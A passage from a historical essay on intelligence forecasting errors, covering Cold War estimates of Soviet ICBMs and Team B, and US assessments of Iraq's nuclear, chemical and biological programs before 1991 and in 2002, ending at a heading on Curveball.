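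The numbers fit this account but don't prove it. Soviet deployment paused at 209 ICBM launchers between 1963 and 1965, while the United States was building toward more than 1,000, and the Soviet Union then built about 1,600. It may have been reacting to the American missiles, or it may have wanted a large force anyway and been waiting for a better design. Albert Wohlstetter, an influential nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, thought the Soviets mostly followed their own plans. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of his and his wife Roberta's writings, includes the historian Michael Howard's verdict that Wohlstetter "tore to pieces" the idea that Soviet weapons policy was simply a response to an American threat.

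### Forecasts that ran too low

In 1974 Wohlstetter challenged the widespread belief that American intelligence always exaggerated Soviet strength. He found that the forecasts of the 1960s had run too low. The NIE figures that Garthoff collected from declassified documents show the same thing for ICBMs:

| Date of NIE | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
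| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | No more than 209 |
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Whether the agencies seem to have usually overestimated or underestimated Soviet forces depends on which years and weapons one chooses. A reply to Wohlstetter in The New York Review of Books objected that the Soviet threat had very rarely turned out greater than the estimated worst case. This is wrong for ICBMs, whose actual number exceeded the top of the range in all four forecasts from 1963 to 1966, but it is closer to the truth for the Cold War as a whole. Garthoff calls the ICBM forecasts of 1963 to 1968 a notable exception to a persistent tendency to overestimate Soviet forces. In the late 1960s, while still forecasting too few ICBMs,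 analysts also thought the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down incoming missiles. It built one system, around Moscow, and later agreed by treaty to a limit of 100 launchers.

By then satellites were photographing the launch sites, and the NIEs gave accurate figures for the current year and usually for the next year or two. The low forecasts were for later years. The sites for those missiles did not exist yet, so analysts had to judge how many the Soviets would want. They assumed that the Soviets wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", meaning enough missiles to survive an attack and retaliate, and that a few hundred in protected silos would be enough. In 1964 they wrote that they did not expect the Soviets to try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers, and they repeated this for four more years.

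Garthoff finds this hard to understand. The United States also wanted a deterrent, and it had decided that it needed more than 1,000 ICBMs and a large force of missile submarines. Analysts would have made a better forecast if they had assumed that the Soviets would do the same. Instead, they assumed that the Soviets held a theory of deterrence that the US government itself did not follow. The Soviets also had a political reason to want as many missiles as the Americans, since they wanted the world to treat them as equals.

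The Soviet Union reached the 1,450 ICBMs that the Air Force had forecast for 1966 in 1971, five years late. The Air Force had abandoned that forecast by 1964, when it dissented from the agreed estimate with a higher one of 600 to 900 ICBMs by 1970.

### Team B

The low forecasts damaged trust in the NIEs. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* reports that in December 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cited the estimates to argue that American forces were adequate, while the Joint Chiefs, who wanted a new bomber, pointed out how much the estimates had changed in a year. Critics began to ask for competing estimates. A State Department official had already suggested a panel of inside and outside experts in 1966, but a White House staff member dismissed the idea as "another Gaither panel", referring to a group of advisers who had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength in 1957.

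Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the National Intelligence Estimates were complacent about Soviet aims. The CIA's director, William Colby, turned down their proposal for a rival estimate, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976. Several outside experts, chosen for their skeptical views of the Soviet Union, received the same secret data as the official analysts. The historian Richard Pipes led the group, which became known as Team B. Two smaller panels studied missile accuracy and air defenses.

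Team B (1976) argued that the NIEs had consistently underestimated the "intensity, scope, and implicit threat" of Soviet programs. It mainly blamed mirror-imaging, saying that American analysts saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed that Soviet leaders did too. It said the analysts also trusted photographs and other technical data while neglecting what Soviet leaders and officers wrote about war, and missed the combined significance of the weapon programs by judging each one separately. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, that they wanted superiority and might think it within reach, and that the danger could peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

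Some of this criticism was fair, since analysts had misjudged Soviet aims in the 1960s by reasoning about deterrence from an American point of view. But Team B's own claims were often wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and the actual number was 235. It overestimated the bomber's range and the accuracy of the two newest large ICBMs. It predicted a mobile missile defense system that never appeared. It criticized the official analysts for expecting the Soviets to build only a few mobile SS-16 missiles, but the Soviets deployed none. It also saw no sign that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet military spending. In 1982, CIA analysts found that the growth of that spending had slowed to about 2 percent a year starting in 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown.

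One of Team B's arguments was bad whether or not its conclusion was correct. American intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B treated this as a reason for concern. Secret programs do sometimes leave no trace, but an analyst who would become more worried whether or not they found evidence isn't basing that worry on evidence.

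Team B's claims about Soviet aims are harder to check. By 1989 an NIE stated that there was no indication the Soviets had ever been sanguine about the consequences of a nuclear war. Garthoff thinks it is clear in retrospect that they never believed they could win one, but concedes that nobody can fully settle the question. He had also helped write the kind of estimates that Team B attacked, so he is not a neutral judge. Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who commented on Garthoff's paper, agreed that some of the projections were wrong but defended the exercise because he thought it had made analysts face the possibility that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently and considered superiority worth a lot of money.

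Every year from 1974 to 1986, the official estimates (NIEs) overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some projections in the 1970s gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Even in 1990 it had only 10,700 warheads and bombs on all its long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. In 1982 CIA analysts noticed a cause of these errors. The forecast for each weapon looked reasonable, but building them all would have required a huge and unlikely increase in Soviet spending. Judging programs one at a time made the total too large, because analysts assumed every program would succeed and ignored the competition among them for money. Team B had warned that this method would make the total look too small.

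### Did analysts tell presidents what they already believed?

Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* tests another possible explanation for the swings, that errors about the Soviet arsenal followed the views of the president in office. Latham reasons that a president usually can't check a forecast, so the president judges his intelligence director partly by whether the director's reports sound right to him. A director who wants to keep his job then has a reason to shade the reports toward what the president already thinks.

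Latham collected 317 estimates of Soviet heavy bombers, ICBMs and submarine missiles from top-secret reports to seven presidents, from Eisenhower to Reagan. He calculated the error in each estimate by subtracting the actual number, as researchers reconstructed it after the Cold War. He measured how hawkish each president was in two ways. The first was a standard score based on the president's positions on votes in Congress. The second compared the words in the president's speeches on defense with those used by the most liberal and most conservative members of Congress. Latham used only speeches from before the president received detailed secret briefings, so that the intelligence could not have shaped them.

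For each type of weapon, presidents who were one standard deviation more hawkish received estimates that were higher by about 60 missiles or bombers, relative to the true number. The effect was larger for forecasts than for counts of current forces, as one would expect if analysts skew their estimates most when nobody can check them soon. It was too weak to detect in a president's first year, when analysts may still have been learning his views.

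However, Latham acknowledges that the 317 estimates cover only seven presidents, so they are closer to seven pieces of evidence than to 317. Eisenhower fits the pattern poorly, because he ranks as the third most dovish of the seven by his speeches but received the largest overestimates on average. When Latham measures errors as percentages instead of numbers of weapons, the result based on speeches is no longer statistically significant unless he leaves Eisenhower out.

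The history also suggests other causes. Eisenhower's analysts had no satellite photographs until the end of his presidency. Lyndon Johnson, the most dovish president judging by his speeches, received estimates that were far too low, which fits Latham's theory. But Air Force intelligence, which dissented openly and often, also forecast far too few missiles under Johnson. A mistaken assumption shared by all the agencies explains this better than a wish to please him.

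Officials sometimes did put pressure on the analysts. In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted Congress to pay for a missile defense system. Its case would be stronger if the SS-9, a large new Soviet ICBM, carried several warheads that could each hit a different target. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that it did or soon would, but the CIA's analysts disagreed. After Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, intervened, they changed their wording but not their finding. A few months later Laird's office objected to a paragraph saying that the Soviets could not expect to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, removed it, and the State Department restored it as a dissent. Within a year or so all the agencies agreed that the SS-9 did not carry such warheads.

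### Overcorrection or separate mistakes?

The timing of the low forecasts of the 1960s doesn't fit very well with an overcorrection by analysts embarrassed about the missile gap. The estimates of September 1961 and July 1962, which came straight after the embarrassment, were still somewhat too high. The forecasts became too low only later, when analysts settled on the idea that a few hundred missiles would satisfy Moscow. Analysts also underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe while they overestimated ICBMs, and a general mood of alarm or complacency would have pushed both errors the same way.

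The evidence of overcorrection is better for the 1970s. Garthoff writes that the low forecasts made officials more worried about the growing Soviet force and led them to reconsider what the Soviets wanted. He also suggests that analysts overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles from 1977 to 1980 partly because they had underestimated it earlier in the decade, although the immediate reason was a series of Soviet tests that went better than expected.

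These look mostly like separate mistakes with a common weakness. Whenever analysts had to forecast beyond what they could photograph, they relied on a guess about Soviet intentions, and different guesses produced different errors. Knowing the direction of the last error would not have helped them much. An analyst who halved the forecast in 1963 to correct for the missile gap would have made it less accurate, as would one who raised it in 1976 to correct for the underestimates of the 1960s.

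## Iraq before 1991: a nuclear program larger than anyone had estimated

American analysts misjudged Soviet missiles largely because they guessed wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted, but they guessed right about Iraq's aims. By 1989 they presumed that Saddam Hussein's government wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons, because it was buying nuclear equipment for which it had no immediate use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Early Western Assessments*. They did not know that Iraq had been developing enrichment machines since 1982, mainly of a type they thought nobody would choose.

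### What officials said in 1990

In November 1989 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq could probably develop a nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s if it had foreign technical help. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy dissented, giving the late 1990s as the earliest date even with such help. The agencies knew of only two nuclear sites in Iraq: Tuwaitha, the main research center near Baghdad, and Al Qaim, a phosphate mine that recovered uranium as a by-product. These details come from the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991), written by John Kriese, who chaired the committee that coordinated American intelligence on foreign atomic energy.

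Kriese's committee returned to the question after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. France and the Soviet Union had supplied Iraq with research reactors and highly enriched uranium to fuel them. The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent inspectors to check that Iraq was not diverting the fuel to weapons. In November 1990 the committee concluded that the fuel contained enough uranium for at least one bomb and that Iraq could extract it, but that Iraq had probably not finished a workable design. The committee stood by the 1989 estimate, except in the case that Iraq began a crash program. *Case Study*, a chapter in a later presidential commission's report on intelligence about Iraq, records that the agencies expected no Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s because they had not detected "a formal, coordinated nuclear weapons program".

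On November 22, President George H. W. Bush told American troops in Saudi Arabia that people who measured Saddam's atomic timetable in years "may be seriously underestimating" the threat. A poll two days earlier had found that most Americans would not support a war over oil but would support one to keep Iraq from getting the bomb. Two days after the speech, Bush's national security adviser and defense secretary acknowledged that there was no new evidence. Bush had relied on a worst case in which Iraq hurried to make a bomb from its reactor fuel.

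David Albright, a scientist at the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and Mark Hibbs, a nuclear trade journalist, thought this was exaggerated. In *Hyping the Iraqi bomb* (1991), they put credible estimates of the time Iraq needed to produce weapon-grade uranium at five to ten years. They also complained that hawks had reversed the burden of proof. One defense consultant had told the Senate that people should ask why Iraq wouldn't have done the work for a bomb, instead of demanding proof that it had.

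President Bush and his intelligence agencies disagreed less than it seemed. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that in 1990 analysts thought Iraq might make one crude bomb in less than a year with a crash program, but was five to ten years from producing bombs regularly. Bush used the short estimate without saying that it assumed a crash program.

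When the air war began in January 1991, some officials thought they had worried too much. After a briefing by the CIA and other agencies on January 18, David Boren, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, reflected that the government had seriously overestimated Iraq's nuclear capability. In April, Kriese's talking points stated that the bombing had delayed any bomb made with Iraq's own material until the next century. Inspectors arrived in Iraq in May.

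### What the inspectors found

The ceasefire required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and give them up. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections with help from a new UN commission, and governments supplied intelligence about where to look. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) describes the first year of inspections. Jay Davis, an American physicist, served on two of the teams, and David Kay, an IAEA official, led three.

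During the inspectors' first visit, in May 1991, an electrical engineer fled Iraq and described a huge project to enrich uranium with magnets. His account helped the inspectors make sense of Tarmiya, a large complex north of Baghdad. During the war, the Americans had thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. After a plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, hundreds of Iraqis rushed to carry equipment out. This convinced the Americans that the site was important, so they destroyed it and an identical complex at Ash Sharqat, without knowing that these were Iraq's two largest enrichment plants.

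Tarmiya's main building measured 80 by 120 meters, and more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers stood beside it. The inspectors could see that the site had made neither centrifuges nor missiles. *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a collection of press summaries from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, reports that John Googin, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, recognized from the inspectors' photographs that the Iraqis had been building calutrons there. Calutrons enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

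A calutron turns a uranium compound into vapor, gives the atoms an electric charge and fires them through a vacuum between the poles of a large magnet. The magnet bends their paths into circles. Uranium-238 is heavier, so it follows a slightly wider circle than uranium-235, and the two land in separate collecting pockets. The radius grows with the square root of the atom's mass, so the two radii differ by only about 0.6 percent. In the largest Iraqi machines, the radius was 1.2 meters and the difference between the two radii was less than a centimeter. A stronger beam carries more uranium but tends to spread and blur the two paths. Each machine therefore collects very little, and a country needs dozens of them to make a bomb.

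Iraq did not admit to its enrichment programs until inspectors caught it moving the equipment. On June 28 they arrived without warning at a military compound near Fallujah. The guards refused to let them search it but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. Many of the trucks carried calutron parts. Under pressure from the UN, Iraq then declared the programs.

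Iraq had tried at least five enrichment methods, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997), the fullest technical account. Calutrons came first. Engineers also worked on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. They had given up on pushing the gas through porous barriers, had made little progress with lasers, and were preparing a pilot plant for a chemical method. Iraq also planned to combine methods. If another process first raised the uranium-235 content from 0.7 to about 2.5 percent, the calutrons at each site could produce 40 to 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year instead of about 15.

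The centrifuge effort began in August 1987 and depended heavily on foreigners. A year later a German engineer, Bruno Stemmler, brought secret drawings to Baghdad, and he and others later supplied technical reports and parts. Iraq planned a plant for 1994 with 1,000 centrifuges, enough to make 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. By the time of the war it had tested only single machines. But it had bought enough parts for 10,000 centrifuge motors, which led to false reports that it was ready to build 10,000 centrifuges.

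Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a bomb. In September 1991 Kay led 45 specialists into two buildings in Baghdad, where they found the program's records. Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for four days, during which the inspectors read documents to headquarters over the telephone. The team brought out about 70,000 pages. The papers described an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of uranium until it sustains a fast chain reaction.

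Iraq had not finished designing a bomb. The inspectors' report of October 1991, which Davis and Kay quote, found that Iraq had not yet achieved a practical system. Albright reports that inspectors thought Iraq could have finished a design by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems. The version nearest completion was about 120 centimeters across, while Iraq's missiles needed one of 70 to 80. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* makes the stronger claim that Iraq had a successful design and lacked only the uranium.

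### A large program with little to show for it

Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq's nuclear program had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and had cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The American target list of January 16, 1991, contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty, sixteen of which they called main facilities.

The program's cost is uncertain. Davis and Kay put the Tarmiya complex alone at $2 billion to $3 billion, but Albright found that Iraq had budgeted about $165 million for its buildings and power supply, not counting the machines. The number of scientists is also a poor measure of expertise, since Albright thinks only a few hundred people were essential.

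Iraq's calutrons produced very little enriched uranium. Iraq declared that those at Tuwaitha had made 640 grams enriched to an average of 7.2 percent, and those at Tarmiya 685 grams enriched to about 4 percent (the Wisconsin Project gives 3 percent). Together these amounts contained roughly 74 grams of uranium-235. Iraq's target for a first bomb was 15 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, which contains about 14 kilograms of uranium-235. After nine years of work, Iraq had collected about half of one percent of the uranium-235 it needed for that bomb.

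These figures come from Iraq, which had lied repeatedly. When Iraq admitted to only half a kilogram in July 1991, the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, said he could not be sure this was everything (Los Angeles Times, 1991). But Albright later checked the program's seized monthly reports, which Iraqi engineers had written for their own superiors, and they also describe machines that kept breaking down.

### Why analysts missed the calutrons

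The United States had stopped using calutrons to make bomb material after the Second World War because they were slow and inefficient, and American analysts assumed that Iraq would not want them either. Davis and Kay call this a major error, which the IAEA and independent experts shared, and argue that everyone had overlooked how much modern electronics could improve the old machines.

Iraq's calutrons worked badly, and analysts were mostly right that calutrons were a poor way to enrich uranium, but they wrongly inferred that Iraq would avoid them. When Iraqi scientists compared methods in 1981, they noted that the United States had published much of the calutron technology, that the main equipment was on no export control list, and that Iraqi engineers could build it at home because it had no fast-moving parts. Centrifuges were better machines, but Iraq could not make them without export-controlled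 foreign parts. This was another case of mirror-imaging, because the analysts judged the methods by efficiency when Iraq needed one it could build without outside help or attention.

Export controls also affected what analysts could see. In early 1990 American and European officials stopped Iraqi attempts to buy centrifuge parts in Germany and Switzerland. Around the same time, a sting at Heathrow caught Iraq buying capacitors suited to firing a bomb's detonators. Kriese thought the capacitor purchase was the first direct evidence of work on a weapon design. The evidence from these cases was accurate, but it concerned only the centrifuges and the weapon design. Iraq's most advanced enrichment effort needed far fewer suspicious imports. American analysts had made a similar mistake in 1949, when real evidence of Soviet heavy water distracted them from the graphite reactors.

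Iraq bought some calutron parts abroad but split up the orders. An Iraqi electrical agency had European foundries cast the iron magnet cores in a rough shape that would look harmless, and Iraqi factories machined them to size. The agency ordered the first pieces directly from a foundry and another 28 through a German company, according to the CNS summaries.

International inspections did not reveal the program because the IAEA checked only the nuclear material that a country declared. It could demand special inspections elsewhere but had never done so, and its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Its inspectors visited the reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi engineers developed calutrons in the same complex.

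In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, before it started operating. Iraq then decided to keep any uninspected work strictly secret. It buried the power lines at Tarmiya to conceal how much electricity the plant used. It also built a second plant, at Ash Sharqat, without foreign contractors, so that one might survive if an enemy found the other. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the strike led Iraq to start a covert weapons program, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult route.

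With so little information, the lack of a visible program was weak evidence that an Iraqi bomb was still far off. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the 2003 war, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote in July 1991 that it could not exclude a larger Iraqi stock of bomb material "given our lack of intelligence".

### How close Iraq was to a bomb

The first postwar estimates of how much longer Iraq had needed were short. In July 1991 Davis said that Iraq had been six months from large-scale enrichment, according to a newspaper report that the Global Policy Forum quotes. A year later he and Kay estimated that it had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The CNS summaries include two estimates for a crude bomb: 12 to 18 months from Kay, and 24 to 40 months from Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's work in Iraq. Fox News' *Scientist*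 reported that Noman al-Noaimi, a former director-general of the Iraqi program, told the Associated Press in 2004 that Iraq had been three years from a bomb.

| Who made the estimate | What Iraq would have had | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kay | A crude bomb | 12 to 18 months |
| Davis and Kay | Material for one bomb | 18 to 30 months |
| Zifferero | A crude bomb | 24 to 40 months |
| Al-Noaimi | A bomb | 3 years |
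| Albright | Material for one bomb, from natural uranium | Mid-1993 at the earliest, probably at least a year or two later |

The estimates were short partly because inspectors misunderstood a figure. Iraqi officials told them that some calutrons at Tuwaitha had an "availability" of 35 percent, which the inspectors took to mean that the machines ran at full design strength 35 percent of the time. The figure was the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. Albright calculated from the monthly reports that these machines had done the equivalent of running at full strength only about 15 percent of the time in 1990.

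Performance was worse at Tarmiya, where the eight working calutrons should have collected about 115 grams of uranium-235 a month. In November 1990, their best month, they produced 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent, which contained 6 grams of uranium-235. At that rate, even the full set of 70 large machines would have needed more than twenty years to collect enough for one bomb. Albright thought Iraq could have fixed the machines with enough time and money, so the date of a first bomb would have depended on how quickly it did so.

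The program's managers made its progress harder to judge by misleading Saddam. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes many meetings in which scientists blamed one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. In April 1987 the program's scientific leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, told senior colleagues that they would miss the deadline. One of them asked whether anyone would tell Saddam, but nobody did. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) recounts this from her book *Unclear Physics*. A spy in Saddam's office might therefore have overestimated the program's progress.

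Braut-Hegghammer still thinks that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, because the program had begun to improve after a reorganization and more foreign purchases. Some Iraqi scientists disagreed, including one who told the Associated Press (2003) that the work had been "like building sand castles". But Iraqis speaking after the 2003 invasion had reasons to understate the program, and inspectors who wanted to continue their work had reasons to exaggerate it. Albright's technical analysis, which relies less on recollection, is also consistent with a date in the mid-1990s.

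In August 1990 Iraq began a secret crash program to make one bomb from its reactor fuel within six months. By January 1991 the work was several months behind, and Albright thinks Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device before the summer or the end of 1991. Outsiders learned of the program only in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programs, defected. British analysts doubted that year that Iraq had enough material for even one bomb, according to the inquiry's chapter *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*.

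Bush's worst case was therefore closer to what Iraq was attempting than his critics knew, although his advisers had no evidence for it. The agencies had identified the same possibility, but their main forecast assumed that Iraq had no crash program, when in fact it had begun one three months earlier.

### Size, route and date

The agencies' largest error was about the program's size. They knew of two of its more than twenty sites, and this tenfold underestimate influenced their judgments of Iraq for years. They also missed Iraq's main method of enriching uranium, although they were right that Iraq wanted centrifuges and was still at an early stage of developing them.

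The agencies were much closer on the date. If Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb around 1995, a forecast of the late 1990s was perhaps two to four years too late, and the early end of the 1989 range was about right. The State Department and the Department of Energy, which had dissented and favored a later date, were further off. The agencies came this close partly because two errors offset each other. They did not know about most of the program or how badly it was going.

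## Iraq from 1991 to 2003: weapons programs that no longer existed

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles, only some chemical munitions made before 1991. Iraq had destroyed its hidden weapons soon after the Gulf War and had never restarted the nuclear work. The agencies had missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War, and the memory of that mistake was a major reason they overestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 2002.

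### From "could" to "has"

After 1991 analysts watched for reconstitution, the rebuilding of a weapons program that has stopped or been destroyed. In 1994 the agencies' joint committee on foreign atomic energy judged that Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear program in secret but had not yet begun. Analysts thought a serious centrifuge effort would take five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. The committee repeated this figure in October 1997. It had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, but six years had passed since the war. According to *Case Study*, by the commission that President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the intelligence failure, the committee could not be certain whether the effort had already begun.

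The estimate was almost useless as a forecast because analysts didn't know when, or whether, Iraq had started. If it had started in 1991, it could have had the material between 1996 and 1998. If it was only starting in 1997, it would not have the material until 2002 to 2004. Analysts had faced the same problem with the Soviet bomb, when they didn't know the starting date of the first reactor.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to much more than it had before, including 30,165 liters of biological agents and 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads armed with them. Analysts had thought it might have made up to 1,000 liters before the Gulf War. Kamil told UN inspectors that Iraq had since destroyed its weapons, but analysts paid more attention to the evidence that Iraq had lied for four years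 and that they had again underestimated its programs.

Inspections ended in 1998, after Saddam stopped the inspectors from doing their work. As late as December 2000, the agencies wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps toward rebuilding its nuclear program. In 2004, the Carnegie Endowment judged that the agencies had been generally accurate about Iraq's nuclear and missile programs until 2002 but had overestimated its chemical and biological weapons.

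The agencies' wording became firmer as new reports arrived. In the late 1990s they wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons, and in October 2002 they wrote that it had them. Earlier in 2002 they put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 10 to 100 metric tons. By October they had raised the estimate to 100 to 500 metric tons, and they thought Iraq had made much of the stockpile in the previous year.

### The October 2002 estimate

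The agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programs. Four senators asked for one between September 9 and September 17, 2002, during the debate over going to war, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* quotes a Department of Energy analyst as saying that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". But most analysts thought more time would have improved the wording without changing the main judgments, and the committee agreed. Much of the text came from papers the agencies had already approved, so the hurry cannot explain most of the errors.

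In May 2003 the US government created the Iraq Survey Group to find out what had happened to the weapons. According to a CIA account, military and CIA teams had been searching separately, and this wasn't working. David Kay, who had led some of the 1991 inspections, directed the search first, followed by Charles Duelfer, another former UN inspector.

| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Confidence and dissents | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
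|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear program | Iraq was rebuilding it and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009 | Moderate confidence; the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented | No attempt to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Aluminum tubes | Iraq wanted them for centrifuges | The Department of Energy and the State Department's bureau dissented | Rockets were the best explanation |
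| Biological weapons | Iraq had them, with a larger program than before 1991 and mobile factories | High confidence | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992; no mobile factories |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq had resumed production and probably had 100 to 500 tons | High confidence that it had chemical agents | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
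| Small drones | Probably for spreading biological agents | The Air Force dissented | For reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Some flew beyond the UN limit of 150 kilometers; Iraq also kept up to a few dozen Scuds | None noted | Some did exceed the limit; no Scuds after 1991 |

The agencies were most accurate about missile range, which they could measure from outside Iraq. They were right that the drones could carry biological agents, but wrong about what Iraq wanted the drones for.

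The claim about drones shows how hard it was to correct an estimate once the agencies had agreed on the text. An Iraqi buyer had ordered autopilots and software for mapping the United States, and the agencies wrote that this "strongly suggests" an interest in attacking the country. While they were finishing the estimate, a CIA analyst found that the supplier's website had offered the software as an option with the autopilots, so the buyer might have ordered it by mistake. The analysts' doubts reached the CIA's director, George Tenet, only after the agency heads had met, and he left the wording unchanged. By March 2003, days before the invasion, the CIA considered the question open.

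A week before Congress voted on the war, the CIA published an unclassified version of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) finds that this version dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings. The public version also left out the dissents of the State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force, and the judgment that Saddam was unlikely to use his weapons against the United States unless he feared for his regime. The paper accuses Tenet of misconstruing his own agencies' work. According to the commission, however, the White House had asked for a public paper in May, before anyone had requested the classified one, and the caveats disappeared when officials tried to make the two match. The public version also omitted some of the more alarming claims, which is more consistent with confusion than with a plan to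 mislead. But members of Congress who read only that version could not have known how much the agencies disagreed.

### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy a very large number of high-strength aluminum alloy tubes, 81 millimeters in diameter. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them as rotors, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which knew more about enrichment than any other part of the government, thought they were for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket.

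The tubes Iraq was now ordering had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those in its 1996 Nasser 81 rockets. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used this alloy in the rocket, and the Department of Energy had circulated the measurements in August 2001, so the match was easy to check.

Yet in September 2002 the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. The center thought the walls were too thick and the specifications too exact. Its two main rocket analysts later said they hadn't known the dimensions of the Nasser 81. They had also overlooked that Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries made rockets from the same alloy. The center's opinion made CIA analysts more confident. That month a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian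 rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but badly. The prototype Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War could enrich four to five times as much uranium as a machine made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country trying to get the bomb had ever run so many centrifuges.

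CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor, and that before 1991 it had worked on an old type of centrifuge with thick aluminum rotors. Their first point was a sensible lesson from Iraq's calutrons, which analysts had failed to expect because calutrons were inefficient. The Department of Energy expected Iraq to return to the better German design, the same kind of reasoning that had failed in 1990. But its analysts also knew the dimensions of the rocket, which made the argument about centrifuges much less important.

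Some of the other evidence that the tubes were meant for centrifuges was weaker than it looked. Their specifications were less exact than those Iraq had used for centrifuges before, and Iraq would have had to rework the tubes, which would have wasted the precision. The estimate treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube without the exact specifications.

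The tubes' specifications were still odd for a rocket. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had used less precise tubes in the past and was accepting lower-quality local ones just before the war. It concluded that engineers afraid of their demanding boss had tightened the specifications to appear to be fixing the rocket's poor accuracy. Analysts in Washington could hardly have guessed this, but they didn't need to, because the tubes' dimensions were already strong evidence that they were for rockets.

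Nearly all the agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but their reasons were incompatible. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency relied on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes and would not have reached this judgment without them. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on the other evidence, including attempts to buy magnets and reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The Niger reports came from forged documents, one of which referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. If the Department of Energy was right about the tubes and the CIA was right that the other evidence alone was too weak, there was no good case that Iraq was rebuilding its program. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, judging that Iraq was making at most a limited effort.

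### Curveball

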